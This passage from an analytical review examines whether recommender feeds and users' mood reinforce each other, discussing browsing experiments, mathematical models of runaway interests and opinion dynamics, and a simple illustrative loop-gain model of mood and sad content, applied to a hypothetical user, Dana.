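To test the fourth link directly, researchers would have to change people's mood and then observe what they look at. One of the four studies in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) comes close to this. In that study, 55 people read two very negative web pages, taken from the most negative ones that participants in an earlier study had visited on their own, and 47 people read two neutral pages. Everyone then browsed the web freely for ten minutes and submitted their browsing history.

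Kelly and Sharot found that people who read the negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards, with a regression coefficient of −0.50 after adjusting for earlier mood, age and gender. The printed average moods for the two groups contradict both the coefficient and the text, so their signs are probably reversed. The effect is far larger than those in the feed experiments, which is unsurprising because Kelly and Sharot measured mood immediately after people read pages selected for being unusually negative.

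In the ten minutes of free browsing, the same people then visited pages with more negative wording than the neutral group did. Kelly and Sharot scored each page by the words in its text, and the average negative score was 0.034 for these people and 0.026 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.44 SD. The study had only 102 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.8 SD.

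Kelly and Sharot conclude that a worse mood led people to visit negative pages, which would complete the feedback loop. Their experiment shows that reading negative pages makes people more likely to visit other negative pages, but mood is only one possible reason. Someone who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity, while feeling no worse than before. The researchers changed mood only by changing what people read, so they can't separate the two explanations. They could do so by lowering people's mood with something other than web pages, such as sad music, and then letting them browse.

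In two of their other studies, people who reported a lower mood before browsing visited slightly more negative pages, with a correlation of about 0.1 in the larger study. This fits the mood explanation, but whatever lowered their mood might also have affected what they looked up.

The fourth study points toward self-correction. Participants chose among three search results on the same topic, and some saw labels indicating whether each page tended to make readers feel better or worse. Those who saw the labels picked negative pages less often. In a follow-up, 200 people all saw the labels and picked the positive page 48% of the time and the negative page 24% of the time. Kelly and Sharot did not select these people for low mood, so we can't tell from this result what Dana would do on a bad Sunday. But the follow-up suggests that many people avoid upsetting material when they know what they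 are choosing.

In the browsing experiment, people decided which page to open next, a choice that users of a ranked feed rarely make. In Dana's feed, the next video is already playing, and her engagement is measured by how long she stays. A low mood could make her linger on a sad video that she would never have searched for. It could equally lead her to search for a comedian while swiping past sad videos at her usual speed. Kelly and Sharot did not measure how long people spent on each page, and their method left out images, videos and password-protected sites such as social media platforms. They suggest that recommenders trained on past behavior could strengthen the loop. Their experiment makes this more plausible, but they did not test how mood affects watch time.

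### Small averages and large effects in a few people

An average effect close to zero can include large effects on some users. If a change to the feed lowers average mood by 0.02 SD, everyone's mood might have fallen by that amount, or mood might have fallen by a full standard deviation in 2% of users and not at all in the other 98%. On a platform with 100 million users, that 2% would be two million people. Effects can also cancel out. If sad videos comfort half the audience and upset the other half equally, the average effect is zero.

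Everything the feed experiments have found is therefore compatible with large effects in a few people, but also with no large effects at all. Finding participants who got much worse after their feeds changed wouldn't show that the change was the cause, because some people in the control group will also have got much worse. Each person had only one version of the feed during the experiment, so we don't know how they would have felt with the other.

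To find out whether a feed affects some users more than others, researchers can measure mood before the experiment and decide in advance to compare the effect in people who started out low with the effect in everyone else. They can also look at the whole spread of scores. If a sadder feed badly affects a small minority, the group that received it should have more people with very low scores than the control group, even if the averages barely differ. The most direct method is to switch each person's feed back and forth several times, in random order, and see whether their mood changes with it each time. This works best for effects that fade quickly, since a lasting effect would carry over into the next period.

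The toxicity experiment hints at how the spread of scores could help show whether an effect falls equally on everyone. Average symptoms rose by only 0.15 SD, but the share of people above the cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 SD, at most about 6% of people would cross any single cutoff. The larger figure could mean that the filter mainly affected people who were already near the cutoff. But an equal effect on everyone remains possible, because symptom scores don't follow a bell curve, people had more than one questionnaire on which to cross a cutoff, and the margin of error on the 12 points extends down to about 5.

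### The missing trial

None of these experiments varied the number of sad posts in the ranked feeds of people in a low mood and then followed those people for weeks. Facebook reduced emotional posts for a week, but it did so for users in general and did not measure their mood. The trials that lasted longer and used good questionnaires changed political or toxic content. A trial that fits Dana's case would recruit people with low mood and randomly vary how close together sad videos appear in their feeds. It would record mood every day along with watch time, to test whether the feed affects mood and whether a person in a lower mood lingers longer on the next sad video.

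A trial with a single mood survey would need about 1,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, and almost 80,000 for an effect of 0.02 SD. Measuring each person's mood beforehand reduces these numbers, but comparing subgroups increases them. Outside researchers also depend on desktop browser extensions, but much of the concern is about videos that people watch on their phones.

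The ethical limits are harder to get around. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial that shows more sad videos to people who already feel low, especially teenagers. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, chose to observe Twitter users without changing what they saw, noting that manipulating content on a large scale has unknown consequences for the people involved. Asking for consent can also bias the results, because people who know that a study is about sad videos may watch and answer differently. To address this, Piccardi and colleagues asked for consent but told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose. About three quarters of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

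Researchers could avoid the most obvious harm by only reducing the number of sad videos or spreading them out. Comparing this feed with the ordinary one would still test whether the ordinary feed lowers mood. But the toxicity filter also looked harmless, and anxiety and depression symptoms rose among the people who used it. Even this kind of trial would therefore need regular checks on participants' symptoms and a rule for when to stop.

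## Models in which interests run to extremes

The experiments on people each tested one or two links of the loop, over a few months at most. A mathematical model can simulate the whole loop for any length of time, but its author has to assume how the user responds. Jiang and colleagues published a model in 2019 in which a user's interests can move arbitrarily far from where they began. They call this *degeneracy*. Their model covers interests rather than mood, but reports of feeds that keep getting sadder describe a similar runaway process.

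### Interest as a number

In the model, the user has a level of interest μₜ(a) in each item *a* at each step *t*. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as videos about grief. A large positive value means the user is keen on the item, and a large negative value means they dislike it. At each step the system shows some items and the user responds, which can change the user's interests.

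The distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ combines the changes in all the interests since the start into one number. Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of degeneracy:

- *Weak degeneracy*: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance eventually exceeds any limit we name, but it may shrink again in between.
- *Strong degeneracy*: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞. The distance eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it.

Both must hold with probability 1. To separate the user's part from the recommender's, Jiang and colleagues first suppose that the system shows one item repeatedly. The user's interest in it, μₜ, then follows μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + f(μₜ, ξₜ), where f is the change at each step and ξₜ is random noise.

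The first theorem gives a condition for weak degeneracy. Apart from a technical requirement of continuity, there only has to be some level μ° such that interest at or above it always has some chance of rising further, P(f > 0) > 0, and interest at or below it always has some chance of falling further, P(f < 0) > 0. The second theorem adds two conditions and concludes that degeneracy is strong. No single step can exceed a fixed size, and the average step must be above some positive number ε when interest is very high and below −ε when it is very low.

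The first theorem's conditions are weak enough that even a stable mood can meet them. One example is a daily mood score that keeps half of yesterday's distance from its usual level and adds some bell-curve noise. It recovers quickly from any bad day and would stray six standard deviations from its usual level only about once in a million years. It is still weakly degenerate, because it always has some chance of moving further out, so weak degeneracy is not evidence of a spiral. That evidence requires the second theorem, which assumes that mood is pushed away from the middle on average.

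### Two users who start out alike

The difference between runaway and settling is easiest to see without noise, when interest follows a straight-line rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here k is how strongly current interest affects its own growth, and b is a constant push. The table shows two invented users who both start with an interest of 1.

| Times shown | k = 0.1, b = 0 | k = −0.1, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
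| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 117.39 | 1.99 |

Each change is 1 + k times the one before, so 1 + k is the loop gain, 1.1 for one user and 0.9 for the other. When k is positive, interest grows exponentially. When k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, which is 2 in this case. (Below −2, it swings back and forth ever more widely.)

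After two showings the users differ by only 0.02, too little for any questionnaire to detect. A short experiment could show that exposure raises interest, but not which column a person belongs in.

### Why accurate recommenders get there sooner

If some of a user's interests grow in this way, the recommender affects how fast they grow through how often it shows each item. Suppose it predicts the user's interests perfectly and always shows the highest-ranked items. The user will probably click on them, each click raises the interest further, and the same items stay at the top. A less accurate recommender spends some of its recommendations on items the user ignores. Jiang and colleagues conclude that perfect predictions combined with this greedy choice lead to the fastest degeneracy, provided that the fastest-growing interests eventually reach the top of the ranking. They call this condition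 the surfacing assumption.

They tested the idea in a simulation with one user and 100 items. The system showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click was 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in the item. This *sigmoid* curve gives 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. A click added a fixed amount δ to the user's interest in the item, and a showing without a click changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and a starting interest between −1 and 1.

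Suppose Dana's interest in grief videos starts at 1 and δ is 0.01. After 500 showings, her interest would typically be about 5, and she would click 99% of the time. If her interest had started at −1, she would typically end up clicking less than 1% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders and averaged the results over 30 runs. From fastest to slowest degeneracy, they were:

| Recommender | How it chooses five items |
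|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every δ and picks the highest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and picks the highest |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item, given past clicks, and picks the highest |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Picks items it has never shown, then ranks the rest by click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
| Random | Picks at random |

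Both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items under every recommender except Random. Random recommendations also moved the user's interests, but much more slowly. The Optimal Oracle ignored whether the user liked an item, so it drove some interests up and others strongly down.

About half the items in this simulation have a negative δ, and interest in those items can't run to plus or minus infinity, although Jiang and colleagues say every interest does. When the user likes such an item, clicks are more common than skips and each click lowers the interest, so it drifts back toward zero, much as people tire of a song they play too often. The feed still filled up with self-reinforcing items, because the self-limiting ones fell in the ranking. So even if a user is prone to runaway interests on only a few subjects, a ranking based on engagement will tend to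 find those subjects.

### Exploration and new items

Recommenders that *explore*, showing unfamiliar items to see how the user responds, usually slow degeneracy because they spread recommendations over more items. But when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the Oracle's ranking, degeneracy sped up. Without noise, the Oracle tended to keep showing the items the user liked best at the start, even if interest in them grew slowly. The noise sometimes led it to show an item in which interest grew faster, and that item then rose to the top of the ranking. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneracy again.

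Exploration puts football and cooking back in Dana's feed during a bad week, but it may also be how the video of the man reading to his dead father first reached her.

The other remedy is a constant supply of new items. If a system shows five items per step and never shows any of them more than 20 times, it needs a new item every four steps on average. A higher limit reduces the number of new items needed, but the pool must still grow linearly to stay within any fixed limit. In simulations of 10,000 steps, Random and UCB roughly stopped degenerating even when the pool grew more slowly than that, while Thompson sampling needed linear growth. The two Oracles kept degenerating at every growth rate because they could keep showing the same favorites instead of the new items.

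The model assumes that interest in one item has no effect on interest in any other, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If watching one funeral video makes Dana more interested in the next, a thousand new funeral videos have much the same effect as one video shown a thousand times. In that case, TikTok's supply of new videos, which arrive faster than anyone can watch them, would not be enough to keep her interests from running to extremes. She would need new subjects, and the supply of those grows much more slowly.

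### Whether every click pushes the same way

For the self-reinforcing items in the simulation, the five-hundredth click raises interest by as much as the first. Interests do not change between showings. The theorems show what follows if users respond this way, but whether users do is a question for psychology.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, built alternatives from three effects that psychologists have studied. *Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Curmei and colleagues represent the user's tastes and each item as points in the same space, and each showing moves the user a fixed fraction g of the way toward the item:

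new taste = old taste + g × (item − old taste)

The steps shrink as the user's taste gets closer to the item. With a single taste that starts at 1, an item at 2 and g = 0.1, this formula produces the right-hand column of the table above. In one cited experiment, each additional exposure to a picture of a product raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

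*Operant conditioning* is learning from consequences. In Curmei and colleagues' version, a user's taste moves toward an item that is better than the user has come to expect, and away from one that is worse. A greedy recommender then produces a cycle. The user likes an item more and more until expectations catch up, and then one slightly disappointing showing starts a decline that ends in boredom. Later, another interest grows in the same way. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature, and say this may be a weakness of their formula.

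In *hedonic adaptation*, feelings return to a baseline whatever the system shows. One cited study found that people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. This is good evidence that people tire of a song, but little evidence about how someone recovers from a bad week.

Curmei and colleagues prove that tastes stay within fixed limits under any mixture of the three effects, whatever the system recommends. The proof depends on their formulas, in which each step moves tastes part of the way toward a point within those limits. They don't claim that the formulas fit real users. Neither group tested its assumptions on data from an actual recommender, so the bounded models don't refute the unbounded one, but they show that the runaway result depends on a particular assumption about how users respond.

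Curmei and colleagues also criticize Jiang and colleagues directly, arguing that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible. This is only partly fair, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results also apply when interest is measured on a scale with two ends. On such a scale, degeneracy means that interest gets ever closer to one end, so the user clicks on some items nearly every time and on others almost never. Curmei and colleagues consider this behavior unrealistic too.

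A bounded change can still be large. If mere exposure alone shapes taste, a feed that keeps repeating one item eventually moves the user's taste all the way to that item, from any starting point.

### Why extremes are not everywhere

Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, points out that typical models of filter bubbles and echo chambers predict full radicalization within a short time, but this has not become widespread even though the technology has been in use for years. He gives three reasons why a loop can exist without driving users to extremes. Users who get bored click on something else, which corrects the system. Each further exposure has less effect because there is a limit to how extreme an attitude can become. And people have friends, jobs and other sources of information that the loop doesn't control.

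The objection is stronger when we compare the simulation with real use. Jiang and colleagues showed their simulated user 25,000 items. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok, reacting to about 360 videos, would reach that number in ten weeks. If ordinary users responded as strongly as the simulated one, their interests would have collapsed onto a handful of subjects by then, and we would see this everywhere. But Jiang and colleagues did not estimate their step sizes from real people. From this comparison, we can conclude that most people don't respond that strongly to most subjects, but not how strongly a few people might respond to a few subjects.

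Trilling accepts that small radicalized groups exist at the fringes of society, so the objection is about how common extremes are. The objection also mostly concerns news and politics. A spiral into sadness that affected one user in a hundred would be hard to detect in the population as a whole.

### A pull back to the start

Some newer simulations do include a force that draws users back. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, Davidson and Ye (2025) simulated 500 users, each with an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single topic. The recommender chose content based on what each user had liked and watched, and on what was popular with everyone. After each video, a user's opinion became a weighted average:

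new opinion = λ × [w × video's stance + (1 − w) × current opinion] + (1 − λ) × initial opinion

Here w is the fraction of the video the user watches, and λ is how open the user is to influence. The last term always pulls the user back toward their starting point.

In the main simulations λ was 0.9, which makes the pull weak. A population that began mostly neutral became more polarized, especially when the recommender stuck closely to content that had already done well. A population that was already split moved slightly closer together. When Davidson and Ye repeated this test with λ at 0.2, polarization fell in both populations at every recommender setting.

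How far a user's opinion moves depends heavily on λ, the strength of the pull. Suppose someone starts with an opinion of 0.1, almost neutral, and sees only videos with a stance of 1, the end of the scale. Under the formula above and Davidson and Ye's rule for watching, that person's opinion settles at about 0.91 when λ is 0.9, but at only about 0.25 when λ is 0.2.

Polarization also depended on what content was available. When the content took only the two most extreme stances, both populations became highly polarized. Adding a neutral option reversed this, because the neutral content went viral and drew opinions toward the middle.

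The model also assumes that people with stronger opinions watch more of the content that agrees with them, and that nobody watches more than about half of a neutral video. Davidson and Ye list the second assumption as a limitation. It gives strong content an advantage in watch time, so the drift toward extremes is partly built into the model.

### Narrowing with no inner change

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), by contrast, leaves out any inner taste or mood that content could alter. Its simulated users choose based on their own past choices and what is popular. The paradox is that recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied while making different people's consumption more alike.

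Barlacchi and colleagues began with real data on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. They simulated two years of choices under eight recommenders, which they retrained every month. They varied the *adoption rate*, the share of choices that users took from the recommendations, from 0 to 100%. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it.

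At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. On Amazon this effect was mild, but purchases across all customers became more concentrated. Under one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When Barlacchi and colleagues instead followed the same users over time, each person's consumption became steadily less even at every adoption rate.

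They attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop. But users at an adoption rate of zero ignore the recommendations, so if their consumption also narrows, recommendations can't be the whole explanation. Part of the narrowing probably comes from the assumption that users draw 40% of the options for their own choices from items they have chosen before.

Collective concentration rose more slowly over time, which Barlacchi and colleagues interpret as the system approaching saturation. The slowdown is weak evidence against a runaway process, because a Gini coefficient can't go above 1 and would have to level off eventually even in a runaway process.

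As in the sock-puppet audits, the narrowing here happens without any change in the user's inner state.

### From interest to sadness

Some features of these models should also apply to sad content. If Dana watches grief videos for longer as she sees more of them, a ranking by watch time will favor them, even with no information about why she watches. More accurate predictions will speed this up. In all the models where content changes the user, the outcome depends on whether the push from the feed is stronger than whatever limits it, and a few days of observation may not reveal which is stronger.

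Mood tends to recover, unlike interests in the runaway model by Jiang and colleagues. If Dana deleted the app for a month, the model would leave her interest in grief unchanged, but her mood would probably return to its usual level. Strong degeneracy requires an average push outward at the extremes, whereas a mood that recovers faster the further it has fallen is pulled back. Mood also has a lowest point, at least on any scale we can measure. Hedonic adaptation and the pull in Davidson and Ye's model are closer to how mood behaves. They suggest that a sad feed could hold Dana's mood below its usual level for as long as the feed stays sad, by an amount that depends on how quickly she recovers.

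Mood also has a wider effect than interest. Jiang and colleagues treat each interest as separate, so a growing interest in grief doesn't change how the user responds to football. A low mood could change how Dana responds to everything in her feed. She might linger on the funeral and swipe past the cooking clip she would normally finish, and both actions would move her profile in the same direction.

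In the runaway model, the formula for clicks guarantees that more interest means more clicks. The experiments haven't established a similar rule for sadness and watching, so a model of the mood loop has to leave open whether sadness makes people watch more or less.

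## A model with mood as the hidden state

The simplest model of the mood loop needs two numbers, one for the user and one for the feed. The version below is an illustration that uses round numbers for easy arithmetic rather than parameters fitted to data.

Let *m* be how far Dana's mood is below its usual level, and *s* how far the share of sad videos in her feed is above its usual level. Both are zero on an ordinary day. With a prime (′) marking the next day's value, they change as follows:

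m′ = a·m + b·s + c

s′ = d·s + g·m

A fraction *a* of Dana's low mood carries over to the next day. Each unit of extra sad content lowers her mood by a further *b*, and an outside stress, such as being out of work, lowers it by *c*. A fraction *d* of the feed's extra sad content also carries over, and each unit of low mood adds *g*, because Dana spends longer on sad videos when her mood is low. Both *a* and *d* are below 1, so low mood and extra sad content would each drift back to zero without the other.

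The recommender reacts only to what Dana watches, so *g* combines the effect of her mood on dwelling with the effect of dwelling on the feed. The profile loop is part of *d* because it slows the feed's return to normal even if her mood stays the same.

Let m = 1 mean a mood one standard deviation below usual, and let s = 1 mean 40 extra percentage points of sad videos.

### Loop gain

Suppose the feed stays one unit sadder than usual. Dana's mood drops until the part that wears off each day equals the part the feed adds, which happens at m = b/(1 − a). In the same way, a mood that stays one unit low eventually adds g/(1 − d) to the feed. The loop gain is the product of the two:

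L = bg / ((1 − a)(1 − d))

To find where a lasting stress takes Dana, we look for values that no longer change, so that m′ = m and s′ = s. The second equation then gives s = g·m/(1 − d). Substituting this into the first gives

m = c/(1 − a) × 1/(1 − L)

The stress alone would lower Dana's mood by c/(1 − a), and the loop multiplies that by 1/(1 − L). With a = 0.8, d = 0.9, b = 0.1 and g = 0.1, the gain L is 0.5 and the loop doubles the effect of the stress. If g is 0.25, the gain is 1.25. The formula then gives a negative number, which here means that her mood never settles and both variables keep growing.

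The table shows how far below usual her mood is under a constant stress of c = 0.1, starting from an ordinary day.

| Day | Feed doesn't affect mood (b = 0) | L = 0.5 | L = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 7.07 |

After a week, the three cases differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations, so here too a short experiment would reveal very little about the gain.

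A stable loop also slows recovery from a single setback. Suppose one bad Friday lowers Dana's mood by 1 and no stress follows. After two weeks, 0.04 of the drop is left without the loop, compared with 0.17 with a gain of 0.5. The feed's content is saddest on the eighth day, when about three quarters of the drop has worn off.

The loop can also help Dana. If low mood makes her look for cheerful videos, *g* is negative. At g = −0.1 the gain is −0.5, and the loop reduces the effect of a lasting stress by a third. If sad videos comfort her, *b* is negative instead, and the loop again reduces the effect. But if both are negative, their product is positive and the loop amplifies the effect of stress. Dana would avoid the sad videos that comfort her, and she would feel worse even as her feed became more cheerful.

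### When the gain is above 1

The last figure in the table, a mood seven standard deviations below usual, is not realistic, so something must stop the mood from falling that far. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) deals with the same problem in a model of engagement. In its basic equation, recommendations that are consistently good enough make the user's engagement increase forever. The paper calls this unrealistic and adds a hidden level of interest, between 0 and 1, that runs down with extended use.

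Users can also limit the loop themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that people who know content influences them can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of it. In the mood model, halving Dana's time in the app might halve *b*, which would reduce a gain of 1.25 to about 0.63. If the recommender also responded half as strongly to her, the gain would be about 0.31.

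If nobody intervenes, the extra sad content in the feed grows until it reaches a limit. Suppose that limit is 80 percentage points, or *s* = 2. With a gain of 1.25 and the same stress, Dana's mood then settles at 1.5 below usual. Now suppose she finds a job and *c* drops to zero. Her mood improves only to 1 below usual, because the feed still lowers it, and a mood that low is enough to keep the feed at its limit. With a gain of 0.5, her mood and the feed would both have returned to normal.

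The most important difference between a gain below 1 and a gain above it is how long a low mood can last. If the gain is below 1, the loop makes a bad period worse and longer, but the period still ends after its cause does. If the gain is above 1, a low mood can outlast its cause indefinitely unless something else changes the feed or the user.

### A sad feed with a fixed mood

An automated account corresponds to a model in which *m* never changes. If *m* is fixed at 0.5, the account always watches like a person in a moderately low mood. With g = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the feed equation becomes s′ = 0.9s + 0.05. Even with no change in mood, the extra sad share settles at 0.5, or 20 percentage points, and gets more than halfway there in the first week.

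If the feed had no effect on Dana's mood, her mood would also be 0.5 below usual under a stress of 0.1. With the mood loop and a gain of 0.5, her mood reaches 1 below usual and her feed settles at 40 extra percentage points. The mood loop therefore accounts for 20 of the 40 points. A researcher who saw only Dana's feed could not tell how much of the total came from the mood loop, because a profile loop with a larger *g* could produce all 40.

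### Which studies could supply the numbers

| Parameter | What it measures | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| a | How much of a low mood lasts until the next day | Repeated mood surveys |
| b | How much extra sad content lowers mood | Feed experiments |
| d | How much of the feed's extra sadness lasts | Audits |
| g | How much sad content a low mood adds | Audits, plus experiments on how mood affects dwelling |

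Repeated surveys can mislead if people keep using their usual feeds. With *a* at 0.8, a fifth of Dana's low mood should wear off each day. But with a gain of 0.5, the later part of her recovery is only about 4% a day, because the feed keeps lowering her mood. A researcher who mistook that for her mood's natural pace would estimate *a* at about 0.96 and attribute the loop's effect to Dana's temperament. The surveys should therefore cover periods when people are off the app or when their feeds don't respond to them.

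The existing experiments suggest that *b* = 0.1 is much too high for an average user. At that value, a lasting 40-percentage-point increase in sad videos lowers mood by half a standard deviation, whereas the average effects of changing people's feeds for weeks were mostly too small to detect. The comparison is loose because none of those experiments varied the amount of sad content in this way. But if the lasting effect of that increase were 0.05 standard deviations, the gain would reach 1 only if a drop in mood of a tenth of a standard deviation added 80 percentage points of sad videos to the feed. That is hard to believe, so a runaway mood loop probably requires a user who is far more sensitive than average.

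Audits can supply *d* if the accounts stop lingering on sad videos partway through and the auditors time the feed's return to normal. They can supply only part of *g*, and the rest would have to come from an experiment like Kelly and Sharot's browsing experiment, with watch time recorded as well.

Averages of these parameters can hide the users who matter most. Suppose half of all users have a gain of 0.2 and half have a gain of 0.9. The loop multiplies a stress by 1.25 for the first half and by 10 for the second, an average of about 5.6. Using the average gain of 0.55 would give only 2.2.

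### Telling the two loops apart

A profile loop and a mood loop can both end with a sad user and a feed of sad content, but researchers should see different results when they change one part of the loop.

| Test | Profile loop only | Mood loop |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the same few sad videos into the feed on good and bad days | Dana watches them for equally long | She watches them for longer on bad days |
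| Reset the feed while the outside stress continues | Her mood doesn't change | Her mood improves |
| Copy her account and keep the copy's viewing rule fixed | The two feeds drift equally far | Her feed becomes sadder than the copy's |
| Give some users a feed that doesn't respond to them | They recover from bad events at the usual pace | They recover faster than users with responsive feeds |

The inserted videos should be the same for everyone or chosen at random. Otherwise, Dana might finish more sad videos only because the recommender has gotten better at picking ones that suit her.

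The effect of a single reset fades. Suppose Dana is under constant stress with a gain of 0.5, and her mood and her feed are both 1 unit from normal. If researchers return her feed to normal once, her mood improves for about eight days, to 0.71 below usual, and then worsens again as her continuing low mood pushes the feed away from normal. After 30 days, half the improvement is gone. A survey three months later would find almost no effect, and the researchers could wrongly rule out a mood loop. If they held the feed at its normal level instead, her mood would settle at 0.5 below usual.

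A clear improvement in Dana's mood after a reset shows that the feed was lowering it, but the feed could do that without her mood affecting what she watches. The test with inserted videos checks for that second effect, so researchers need both tests to establish the loop.

Users can't easily run the reset test on themselves. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reports that no platform clearly indicated which of its features would permanently remove a kind of content. Participants guessed, tried several features and remained unsure. The paper also notes that people have little control over watch time as a signal, and one participant described getting drawn into content and "reveling in self-hatred". Researchers who ask people to reset their feeds should therefore record what the feeds show afterwards.

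*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on toxic posts that partly resembles a reset test. In its model, an algorithm that maximizes engagement ends up showing toxic posts with a probability equal to the user's taste for them. This match between user and feed holds for everyone before the experiment, but only for the control group during it. A similar experiment on sad videos, with daily mood ratings, would come close to the test in the table.

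### Published models of compulsion

Several published models have a similar structure. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) describes recommenders and users as coupled dynamical systems, in which each side's next state depends on the other's present state. It sets aside models in which the recommender's estimate changes but the user's internal state does not, though it notes that these also contain feedback loops. The mood loop and the profile loop differ in the same way.

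In many of the models where the user changes, the hidden state is an opinion. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) combines one user's opinion and the recommender's records into a list of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix and adds a random term for what the system shows and whether the user clicks. Typical runs end with a clear majority of recommendations on one side of the issue. The two equations for Dana have much the same form, but their hidden state is a mood that recovers by itself.

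Other models use compulsion as the state. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who moves between healthy activities, neutral ones, brief social media use, prolonged use and the unpleasant aftereffects of overuse. The user chooses by combining a habitual system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with a goal-directed system, which plans ahead. A parameter sets the balance between them.

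Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender only maximized engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform, and few users found a balance. The researchers then added a second module that was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when they stayed too long. This made balanced use more common, but many users eventually left altogether. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made balanced use more stable.

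This model explains how someone can keep scrolling against their own interests, which the two equations for Dana don't. But it has no mood variable. The closest thing is the aftereffects, which depend on how long the user stays rather than what they watch, so a sad feed and a cheerful one of equal length would do the same harm. The model also uses only synthetic data, and the researchers set in advance how addictive the content is for each group.

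Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, did fit a model to real viewing records. They used about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers on a mobile video app, and a second dataset from the Chinese platform Kuaishou. Economists model addiction with a stock of past consumption that makes present consumption more rewarding. In slightly different notation, the version for videos is

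utility = p·C − ½q·C² + w·C·T

Here *C* is the watch time of the current video on a logarithmic scale, and *T* is the stock of earlier watching in the same session. The constants *p* and *q* describe how quickly the current video stops being rewarding. Utility is the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video the user watched. The strength of the effect of past watching, *w*, was consistently above zero in both datasets, which Xu and colleagues interpret as evidence of addictive behavior.

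That interpretation goes further than the fit allows. A person with a free evening may watch every video for longer, which would also make *w* positive. Watch time also appears on both sides of the equation. The stock's decay setting changes the weight tenfold from one video to the next, so *T* is almost entirely a single video's watch time, not a long accumulation. The model is a useful example of how to estimate a hidden state from a platform's records, but it doesn't measure mood or distinguish sad videos from others.

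*Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) simulates a month of interactions on a social network, with all but two parameters calibrated on empirical data. A recommender that maximized engagement made feeds more negative than a chronological feed because users were biased toward negative content. A recommender that ranked by negativity alone showed users 26% more negative content on average, and over 300% more in some cases. The model tracks changes in users' opinions and activity, but not in their mood.

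### Published models of emotion and vulnerability

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite limitation, since it models emotions but uses no real feed data. It simulates 1,000 users for 30 days. An ordinary engagement ranking picks a user's videos until the user has spent three days in a negative or neutral state. A reinforcement learning policy then takes over, and its reward includes a bonus when the user's emotion improves.

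The software infers emotions from the engagement signals themselves, labeling a user who scrolls a lot and watches little as "stressed" and one who uses the app passively as "disappointed". Because this defines mood as a pattern of engagement, the simulation can't test whether mood affects engagement. A second program predicted the labels with 98% accuracy, but this shows only that it could recover them from largely the same data.

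Jain and colleagues report that their system reduced the average number of days in a negative state from 5.22 to 2.14. But a later comparison in the paper gives 14.98 negative days for the full system and 15.45 without the emotional part of the reward. Unless the two comparisons count different things, they contradict each other, and the second implies that the emotional reward had very little effect. The bonus is also given when a user recovers, not when a user stays well, so a policy could in principle earn it repeatedly from a user whose mood keeps falling and rising.

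*First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the feed's effect on the user. Its method, RankAid, gives each user a vulnerability score from 0 to 1. As the score rises, RankAid ranks risky items lower and comforting ones higher. In a test on film ratings, a language model scored each film's risk and comfort from its title, genres and synopsis. Harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations at a vulnerability score of 0 and none at 0.56. At a score of 1, a standard measure of how well the ranking matched users' ratings had fallen by about a third.

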